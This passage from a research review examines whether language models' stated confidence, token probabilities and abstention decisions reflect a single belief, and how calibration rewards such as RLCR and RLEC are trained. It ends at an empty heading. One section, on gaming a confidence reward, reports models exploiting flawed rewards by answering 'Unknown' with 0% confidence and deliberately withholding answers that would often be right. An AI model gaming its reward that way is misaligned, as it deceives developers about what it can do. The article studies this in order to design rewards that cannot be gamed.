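The last three kinds of prompt come in matching sets, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. In the 20% set, for example, a bet wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, so it is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 20%. An instruction to screen above 20%, or to treat a missed case as four times as bad as unnecessary screening, should lead to the same choice.

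Smolin and Wilder give each case a hidden belief *z* between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no prompt *j*, the chance that the model chooses to act is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constant *α<sub>j</sub>* sets how readily the model acts under that prompt, and *β<sub>j</sub>*, which must be positive, sets how strongly its belief affects the choice. The belief can vary from case to case, but within each case it must be the same for all 16 prompts. The stated probability fixes the scale, since its average must equal *z*.

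The researchers fitted the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from a model's three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the judgments. Concordance, which extends AUROC to replies with more than two possible values, was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

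The predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate for a domain or kind of decision that the researchers had left out when fitting the constants. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% as much predictive power above chance as all the other replies combined. It predicted the choices of weaker models less well, and those choices were also less consistent.

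A model can have high concordance without following its instructions, because concordance depends only on the order of the model's beliefs. Suppose a model is told to screen patients above 20% but screens only those above 40%. Its belief would still predict its choices perfectly, but it would make the wrong decision for every patient between 20% and 40%. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the instructed threshold with the one implied by the model's choices, which is the value of *z* at which it acts half the time.

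Of the three models shown, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3-32B and then Gemma 3 4B. In the weaker models, the implied threshold also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. A dislike of risk could explain this, so the difference doesn't show that the models' beliefs changed when the prompt mentioned a bet. The strongest model's threshold was largely unaffected by the wording.

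One objection is that a simple risk score might explain the results. If all 16 replies depended mainly on a patient's age, a single number would predict them well. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim only that describing a model as having a degree of belief helps predict what it will do.

A final experiment measured how much this belief varies between runs. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five times, and the researchers asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two replies about the same patient can therefore disagree because the model reached different conclusions on different runs, even if each reply fits the reasoning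 behind it.

### Why the studies disagree

Barkan and colleagues, both studies by Yamin and colleagues, and Smolin and Wilder all found that models' choices tend to follow their stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues found that models' bets often did not. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) also found a weak link between stated beliefs and actions in small models that played card, dice and board games with hidden information. Where a model's action depended on the state of the game, Qwen chose the best response to its stated belief 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral did so 17 points more often. OLMo did no better than chance.

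The results differ partly because the model's stated probability is in its context when it chooses in some studies but not in others. Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability and the choice in one reply and found almost perfect consistency. Pal and colleagues asked for them separately, so the choice could reflect a different estimate. The revealed-preference study supports this explanation: the consistency of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 74.6% to 100% when the prompt included its earlier probability. Consistency within one reply is therefore weak evidence that the model's choices would fit the same probability in other contexts.

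Capability probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder's results improved steadily with it, and their strongest models are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

Reasoning before acting may also help models act on their beliefs, although the evidence is limited. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated its belief about its position from its internal activations and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The value it lost by acting against its estimated belief fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its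 moves without reasoning, compared with 45.2% with reasoning and 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The 0.467 loss may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the model's preferences as much as a failure to act on its beliefs.

The conflict with the abstention tests is the hardest to explain. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions followed instructed thresholds fairly closely, while the models in RiskEval and in Moon's experiments hardly responded to them. The abstention tests mostly used smaller or older models and thresholds of 50% or more, whereas Smolin and Wilder's highest threshold was 33.3%. The decisions also differ in that recommending a screening test for a patient who is probably healthy still gives the user an answer, while abstaining withholds one. Post-training may have taught models to avoid withholding answers. Testing this explanation would require giving the same model both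 kinds of decision at the same thresholds.

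## Do the three measures reflect one underlying degree of belief?

Smolin and Wilder could predict both the stated probabilities and the decisions of the most capable models from a single inferred number. But they did not test token probabilities, and they asked the models about patients, players and experiments, not about whether the models' own answers were right. The three measures could therefore have different sources.

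A model may form a single internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Token probability, stated confidence and decisions would then be three noisy measures of that estimate. Post-training might distort the scale of each measure differently, but all three would tend to rise and fall together. Alternatively, the network may compute several signals, such as how strongly the evidence favours an option and how ready the model is to commit to its answer, and the three measures may reflect different signals.

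Weak agreement between the measures doesn't show that they reflect different beliefs, because noise also weakens agreement. When Kumaran tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the model's token probabilities and its confidence on a labelled scale had a rank correlation of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. But its confidence on that scale had a correlation of only 0.51 with its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, although Kumaran was asking for the same thing both times. A better test is whether the errors in one measure also appear in another.

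### Correctness and commitment

Kumaran adapted an experiment on rats. A rat smells a mixture of two odours and judges which is stronger, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. How willing it is to wait indicates how confident it is. In Kumaran's version, a language model answers a question, rates its confidence, and then chooses whether to commit to the answer or abstain.

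The main tests used four models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered four-option SimpleQA questions and ten-option science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro, giving eight combinations of model and question set. Kumaran corrected the token probabilities with temperature scaling.

If confidence is an estimate of correctness, and models abstain because an answer is probably wrong, confidence should predict abstention about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran measures any difference with the decision-truth gap:

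$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it withholds. If stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness, the gap (abstention minus correctness) is +0.15.

| | AUROC for correctness | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
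|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labelled scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Corrected token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it stated 100 for almost every answer.)

Stated confidence was a better predictor of what the model would do than of whether it was right. For token probabilities, the gap between the two was near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations. The pattern did not depend on how cautious the models were. When Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the decision prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained.

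### Could noise explain the gap?

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if the model has no separate commitment signal. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 50%. That confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the noise account, stated confidence is an estimate of correctness plus random error, and the model abstains when the total is below a threshold. In the commitment account, stated confidence also contains a separate signal that affects the decision but is unrelated to correctness.

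To test the noise and commitment accounts, Kumaran used the corrected token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness, then used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that this probability predicted. Kumaran argues that if the noise account is right, the remainder is only random error and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the commitment account is right, the remainder should still predict abstention.

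On the labelled scale, the part of stated confidence that token probability could not predict still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse test, the part of token probability that stated confidence could not predict predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

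Kumaran concludes that the commitment account fits better, but the test can't separate the two accounts as defined. In the noise account, random error enters the model's confidence before the model compares it with the threshold, so the error also affects the decision. Suppose the evidence warrants 60% confidence in both answer A and answer B, but random error raises the model's confidence in A to 70% and lowers its confidence in B to 50%. With a threshold of 55%, the model commits to A and withholds B. The error therefore predicts the decision but not whether the answer is correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

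The results count against a version of the single-estimate hypothesis in which each measure has its own independent errors. If stated confidence and the decision shared only an estimate of correctness, whatever helped predict the decision should also have helped predict correctness at least slightly. Instead, something unrelated to correctness affected both. It may be a readiness to commit, as Kumaran proposes, or a mistake in the model's estimate that carries over from stated confidence to the decision.

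Prompt design may also contribute. The prompts for the rating and the decision both showed the answer as the model's own, while the prompt for the token probability did not include it. Anything that makes a displayed answer look convincing could therefore raise both the rating and the chance that the model commits to the answer.

Kumaran found a similar gap in four reasoning models on four sets of questions. It was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The comparison with token probability is weaker here. Token probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and stated confidence ranked right answers better in four of them. The token probabilities also varied little with correctness or abstention, so their near-zero gap here does not show that they track the evidence well.

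### What the network contains after it answers

Kumaran also looked for the two signals inside the open-weight Gemma models, using linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each of the network's activations at one layer by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \cdots + w_dh_d$$

Here *h* is the list of *d* activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *s* is the probe's score. The weights define a direction in *d*-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

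Kumaran trained one probe to predict whether Gemma 4's answer was right and another to predict whether the model would later abstain. Both used the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining. The AUROC was at most about 0.66 for correctness but reached 0.94 for the later decision. Probes using activations from the end of the question reached at most 0.53 and 0.68, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the model had answered. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

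The decision scores formed two clusters, one with 84.3% of the answers and the other with 15.7%. Gemma 4 later committed to 84.7% of the answers and abstained on 15.3%, so the activations were already close to a yes-or-no choice. The directions for correctness and abstention were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine −0.01).

The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that a model's decision depends on its own computations, which the activations record, while correctness also depends on facts that the model may not have learned. We would expect a similar difference for a person with firm but often mistaken beliefs.

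Kumaran then tested whether activations linked to stated confidence affect decisions independently of those linked to token probability. As in the earlier steering experiment on abstention, the study found a direction for each measure by comparing high- and low-confidence answers. In Gemma 4, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48. Kumaran removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that lay along the token-probability direction. Using the rest to steer the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often on 200 test questions. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

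In Gemma 3, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.80, so Kumaran did not try to separate them. The measures may therefore share much more of their source in one model than in another, even when the same developer made both models.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared directions for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one prompt that asked a model only to solve a problem, and another that asked it only to rate its chance of solving it. They estimated the model's accuracy on each problem from 50 attempts.

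In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for accuracy explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions, and a probe for stated confidence explained up to 85%. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when writing a confidence level.

The result depends on how Miao and Ungar computed the directions. When they subtracted average activations under the rating prompt, instead of using the probes' weights, the cosine reached +0.26. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and argue that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But this prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything.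 Written reasoning therefore could not have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

They also steered the models' stated confidence. To find a direction to steer along, they used 11 versions of the rating prompt, most of which told the model how cautious or confident to be. They then compared the model's activations when it stated more than 75% confidence with those when it stated less than 25%. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction moved its average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as 86%. A direction found on maths problems also worked on trivia, and directions from base models worked on their post-trained versions.

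Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer each answer, so that the stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. They averaged 50 ratings per question.

| | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement comes from the probe, which the researchers trained on questions with known answers. Steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate, and a program could print that estimate directly. The experiment confirms that the activations contain useful information about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model has a belief about its accuracy that it normally doesn't report.

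### What a linear direction proves

Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of separate signals. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. Suppose a network had only two activations, *a* and *b*, and they were always equal. A probe that reads *a* and one that reads *b* would have perpendicular directions but give identical scores.

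Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and compared groups of ten directions instead of single ones. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe still predicted stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. This test has the same weakness, because removing *a* from the imaginary network would leave *b* intact.

In their more useful test, they tried to predict stated confidence from the accuracy directions alone. These directions explained less than 6% of its variation, whereas *a* would have predicted *b* perfectly. So the two sets of directions did carry different information. But this result may add nothing to what the models' replies already show. If a model's stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy, a good predictor of one can't be a good predictor of the other.

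A successful probe may also have learned something other than what the researcher intended. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes that identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy on a test without negations. Adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

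An accurate probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but the direction may not represent confidence. For example, a direction that simply made the digit 9 more likely would raise many stated percentages. Kumaran's steering is stronger evidence that a direction represents confidence, because directions based on confidence changed a different kind of reply, the choice between committing to an answer and abstaining.

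### Do language models have credences?

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers who say that a model is 75% confident mean it literally, whether models have such credences, and whether current methods could detect them.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a language model generally mean it literally. Researchers speak of a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, which is a claim about the world and not about the next token, so "confidence" can't just be shorthand for token probability. They also want more than numbers that happen to be calibrated. Many say that they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only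 if a model's own confidence is separate from the numbers it produces. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, and an engineer who uses confidence scores only to decide which answers to check may well be one.

They take a credence to be a real internal state that helps cause behaviour, as it does in people. They consider it plausible that models have such states, which might explain how a model can navigate an environment described in text, though learned patterns in language might also explain this. Probes that detect true statements don't settle whether models have credences, because they would also work if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims.

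Keeling and Street's third conclusion is that, even if credences exist, all the usual methods may fail to measure them. A single stated percentage depends partly on chance, because the model samples it. The share of repeated answers that agree depends on the temperature and sampling method the user chooses. They suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, normally 1, but see no established reason why the resulting shares should equal credences. Post-training makes credences harder to infer from these shares, since a model rewarded for its best guess may give the same answer every time even when it is unsure.

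To measure belief with token probabilities, we need a rule that converts the probability of a word into confidence in a claim. Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with these invented probabilities: "Yes" 55%, "Sure" 10%, "No" 20%, "Probably" 12%, and unrelated words 3%. Keeling and Street reject three possible rules.

| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 55% |
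| Add words that mean the same as "Yes" | 65% |
| Divide that total by the combined total for "yes" and "no" words | 76% |

Using the probability of "Yes" alone ignores "Sure". Adding the probabilities of "Yes" and "Sure" still treats any probability on unrelated words as evidence against the claim. The last rule leaves out "Probably", which also expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 55% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all the figures.

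These objections show that none of the measures is the same thing as a credence, but the measures may still provide evidence of one. A scientist can learn about a hidden quantity from several imperfect instruments by checking whether they respond to the same changes. But Keeling and Street are right that agreement alone may not be enough, because the prompt and the model's output probabilities affect all three measures and could distort them in the same way.

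### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the network. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts or offer them bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now that researchers can compare models' choices across contracts, diagnoses and bets. Their criteria still help show what would make an internal signal a belief:

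- **Accuracy:** the signal should usually be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should give consistent results for related claims. High confidence that Paris is in France should go with low confidence that it isn't.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the signal should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the signal to decide what to write.

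Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree. No single criterion is enough to identify belief, because many other signals could also meet it. For example, a signal that tracks what most people believe could be both coherent and accurate on common facts.

Kumaran's experiments mainly address the criteria of accuracy and use. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction derived from stated confidence changed how often the model abstained, but stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 for correctness on SimpleQA. Steering along the direction for token probability also changed abstention, and token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better, with an AUROC of 0.66, so this direction comes closer to meeting both criteria. But Kumaran didn't test whether it is consistent across related claims or works across many subjects.

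Some evidence counts against coherence and uniformity. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models' confidence in four options, only one of which could be right, added up to far more than 100%. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no signal that meets all four criteria, in which case it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

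### Belief as whatever best predicts action

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view doesn't require a particular signal inside the network. They trace it to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson and the computer scientist John McCarthy.

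Lederman and Mahowald apply this view to how models use names. A model can invent a name and use it to refer to something new. This is easy to explain if the model intends to refer to something, but harder if it only passes on what people have written, as a library does. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should count such cases as evidence that models have beliefs.

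*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a related definition, in which believing a claim means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that claim and one's other beliefs were true. For example, a model that wants points and believes its answer is right will give that answer. Under this definition, choices depend on both beliefs and desires, so a single choice still can't reveal a belief.

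For an interpretationist, stated confidence can still reflect belief even though it predicts a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model's answers are correct. People act on their mistaken beliefs, so a belief should predict a person's actions better than it predicts the facts. Kumaran similarly concedes that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is badly calibrated.

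### When the measures conflict

Suppose a model's corrected token probability for an answer is 60%, but the model states 95% confidence and gives the answer when a wrong one would lose 9 points. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%, so the decision to answer is consistent with the model's stated confidence but not with its token probability.

An interpretationist would test the model under other penalties and wordings. If it keeps acting as though the answer were about 95% likely to be right, then its degree of belief is about 95%, even if token probability better predicts whether the answer is correct. If it answers at every penalty, it may be ignoring the rules. If no single number fits its choices, it may have no definite degree of belief.

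Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria could lead to a different conclusion, because they require a belief to be reasonably accurate on suitable questions as well as to guide action. If the signal behind the 95% were almost unrelated to correctness, even on questions the model should be able to answer, it would be a poor candidate for a belief however well it predicted the model's choices. The signal behind the 60% would be a better candidate if changing it also changed what the model did.

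Keeling and Street's position allows that neither number is the model's credence. The 60% might reflect the model's wording, the 95% might imitate the way confident people write, and the choice might come from a habit of always answering. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need evidence of how an internal state produces each output. They have only begun to collect it, in a few open-weight models.

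## Can training bring confidence and decisions into line with accuracy?

Training that rewards only right answers tends to make models overconfident, and stating a penalty in the prompt often barely changes their decisions. Developers can instead change the training reward, giving points for accurate confidence or deducting points for answers the model should have withheld.

### Why tests reward guessing

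Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations on the way developers score models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70, but also makes 30 false statements. A developer who chooses models by score will keep the second. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't change this while the main benchmarks still favour guessing.

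They also prove that base training leaves some errors that calibration can't remove. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text. Post-training therefore has to teach a model when to withhold an answer.

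They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the question and instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This penalty makes *t* the decision threshold, as in RiskEval. Developers can use the same rule to score a test or to reward a model during training.

### From thresholds to honest confidence

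A reward for good decisions at many thresholds turns out to be a reward for honest confidence. To see why, multiply all three scores by 1 − *t*, which doesn't change which choice is best. A right answer now earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one earns −*t* and abstaining still earns zero. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, giving it earns an average of

$$q(1-t) - (1-q)t = q - t$$

so answering is worthwhile when *q* is above *t*.

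Now suppose that the model states a confidence *p*, and that it answers whenever *p* is above the threshold. The developer doesn't know which threshold a user will choose, so the reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns *y* − *t* at each threshold below *p* and nothing above it, so its average reward is

$$\int_0^p (y-t)\,dt = py - \frac{p^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,y-(p-y)^2\right]$$

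The last step works because *y*² equals *y* when *y* is 0 or 1. The expression in brackets is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The Brier score is the average of that squared error.

If a model states confidence *p* in an answer that has probability *q* of being right, its expected reward is *pq* − *p*²/2. This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The maximum is *q*²/2, which rises with *q*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

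If an answer is 70% likely to be right, a model that states 70% confidence earns 0.245 on average. If it states 95%, it earns 0.214, because it also answers at thresholds between 70% and 95%, where it should abstain. If it states 50%, it earns 0.225, because it abstains at thresholds between 50% and 70%, where it should answer.

The result depends on users' thresholds being spread out. If every user set a threshold of 90%, the reward would depend only on whether the stated confidence was above 90%. A model could then state 0% or 100% every time without losing any points.

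### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with twice this reward, *y* − (*p* − *y*)², which they derived by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual reward for correctness. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50%, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

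The main experiment trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table also shows results on six sets of questions unlike the training data, including trivia, school maths and graduate-level science.

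| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only training, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness-only training, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
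| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the ECE of the stated confidence equalled the share of wrong answers and the AUROC was at chance, so the model was evidently stating nearly 100% confidence every time. RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

On HotpotQA, however, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72. Those probabilities contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. RLCR's main advantage over them there was that its confidence matched accuracy much more closely. On the other datasets, RLCR also ranked answers better than any of the alternatives, although an ECE of 0.21 is still high.

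### Gaming a confidence reward

A reward that combines correctness and confidence can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A wrong answer stated with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so it receives no penalty. If an honest attempt scores below zero on average, the model gets a higher reward by giving such an answer instead.

RLCR's reward avoids this. An honest attempt with a probability *q* of being right earns *q*² on average, which is never negative. But if the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the average becomes *q*(2*q* − 1), which is negative when *q* is below 50%. Log loss has the same problem. If right answers earn 1 + log *p* and wrong ones earn log(1 − *p*), honest attempts lose points on average when *q* is below about 65%.

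In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit such rewards. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The table shows the model's accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
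| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the rewards that could be gamed, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, as the mathematics predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. This was more honest than bluffing, but the model withheld answers that would often have been right. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy when the model was trained on one set of maths problems, but reduced it to almost zero with a harder set. When Tan and colleagues used the Brier score alone, with no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set.

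They also prove which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Each safe reward is a weighted average of the abstention scores over all thresholds, plus a constant bonus that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. A model that states 0% abstains at every threshold, so it scores zero at each one. An honest attempt gains points on average at every threshold below its chance of being right, so the model never does better by giving up.

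The weights let a developer choose which mistakes matter most. In most of the experiments, rewards that weighted low thresholds more heavily produced more overconfident models, while those that weighted high thresholds more heavily produced more cautious ones.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built on the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They wanted a model that would abstain more often when the user set a higher confidence threshold, without being retrained. In their most successful methods, the model always writes an answer, and a program withholds it if the confidence is below the threshold. Averaging the reward over evenly spread thresholds gave the same formula as RLCR.

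The small model Qwen3-4B was trained on maths problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with correctness-only training, the confidence reward raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90 and lowered a smoothed form of ECE from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% against 36.1%. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71. The small model was therefore better at identifying its own mistakes, but it had trained on this kind of problem, whereas GPT-5 was only prompted to state its confidence.

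Wu, Liu and colleagues also took confidence from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. Its smoothed ECE on BeyondAIME was just 0.06. The critic learns to predict success as a by-product of ordinary training, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

The benefits of training the small model on maths carried over only partly to SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and its smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge. The improvement in AUROC partly supports this, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score of 0.341 was worse than the 0.058 it would have scored by stating 0% every time. After training,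 its stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones but was still far too high overall.

The same study trained models to rate each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer. One version multiplied the ratings to get an overall confidence. Ten steps rated 80% each then give 11%, so this confidence can be suitably low for a wrong solution even when the model is overconfident about every step. Another version used the lowest rating as the overall confidence, which encourages the model to find the weakest step. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.79 for the correctness of individual steps, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

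### Why training with explicit targets first failed

Wu, Liu and colleagues had first tried to train the decision directly. They chose a random target for each question, stated it in the prompt and rewarded the model by the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. The model learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often at every target, and too often even when the target was zero. They concluded that random targets made the training signal too noisy.

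*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific cause. The earlier attempt used GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses to a question are wrong and the other four abstain. The table shows how GRPO scores them at two confidence targets.

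| | Target 50% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Scores after subtracting the average | −0.5 and +0.5 | −4.5 and +4.5 |
| Scores after dividing by the standard deviation | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

A mistake should count nine times as much at the higher target, but the division makes the final scores identical. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. The target still affects the scores in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Training still favoured abstentions over wrong answers and right answers over abstentions, but how strongly it did so no longer depended on the target, so the model learned the same level of caution for all targets.

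The new method, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. (Turtel and colleagues had already dropped the division when training forecasters on real outcomes, so that large errors would count for more.) Without the division, a few mistakes at high targets can dominate training, because the penalty is 9 points at a target of 90% and 99 points at 99%. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup> and gradually raises *b* from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change the best decision for each question. The large penalties early on teach the model to tell the targets apart, and the smaller ones later keep training stable.

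Further experiments support this explanation. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again abstained about equally often at every target. Doubling the number of responses per question under the old method didn't help. But removing the division was not enough by itself, since the model also failed to distinguish the targets when *b* was 1 from the start.

### What RLEC achieved

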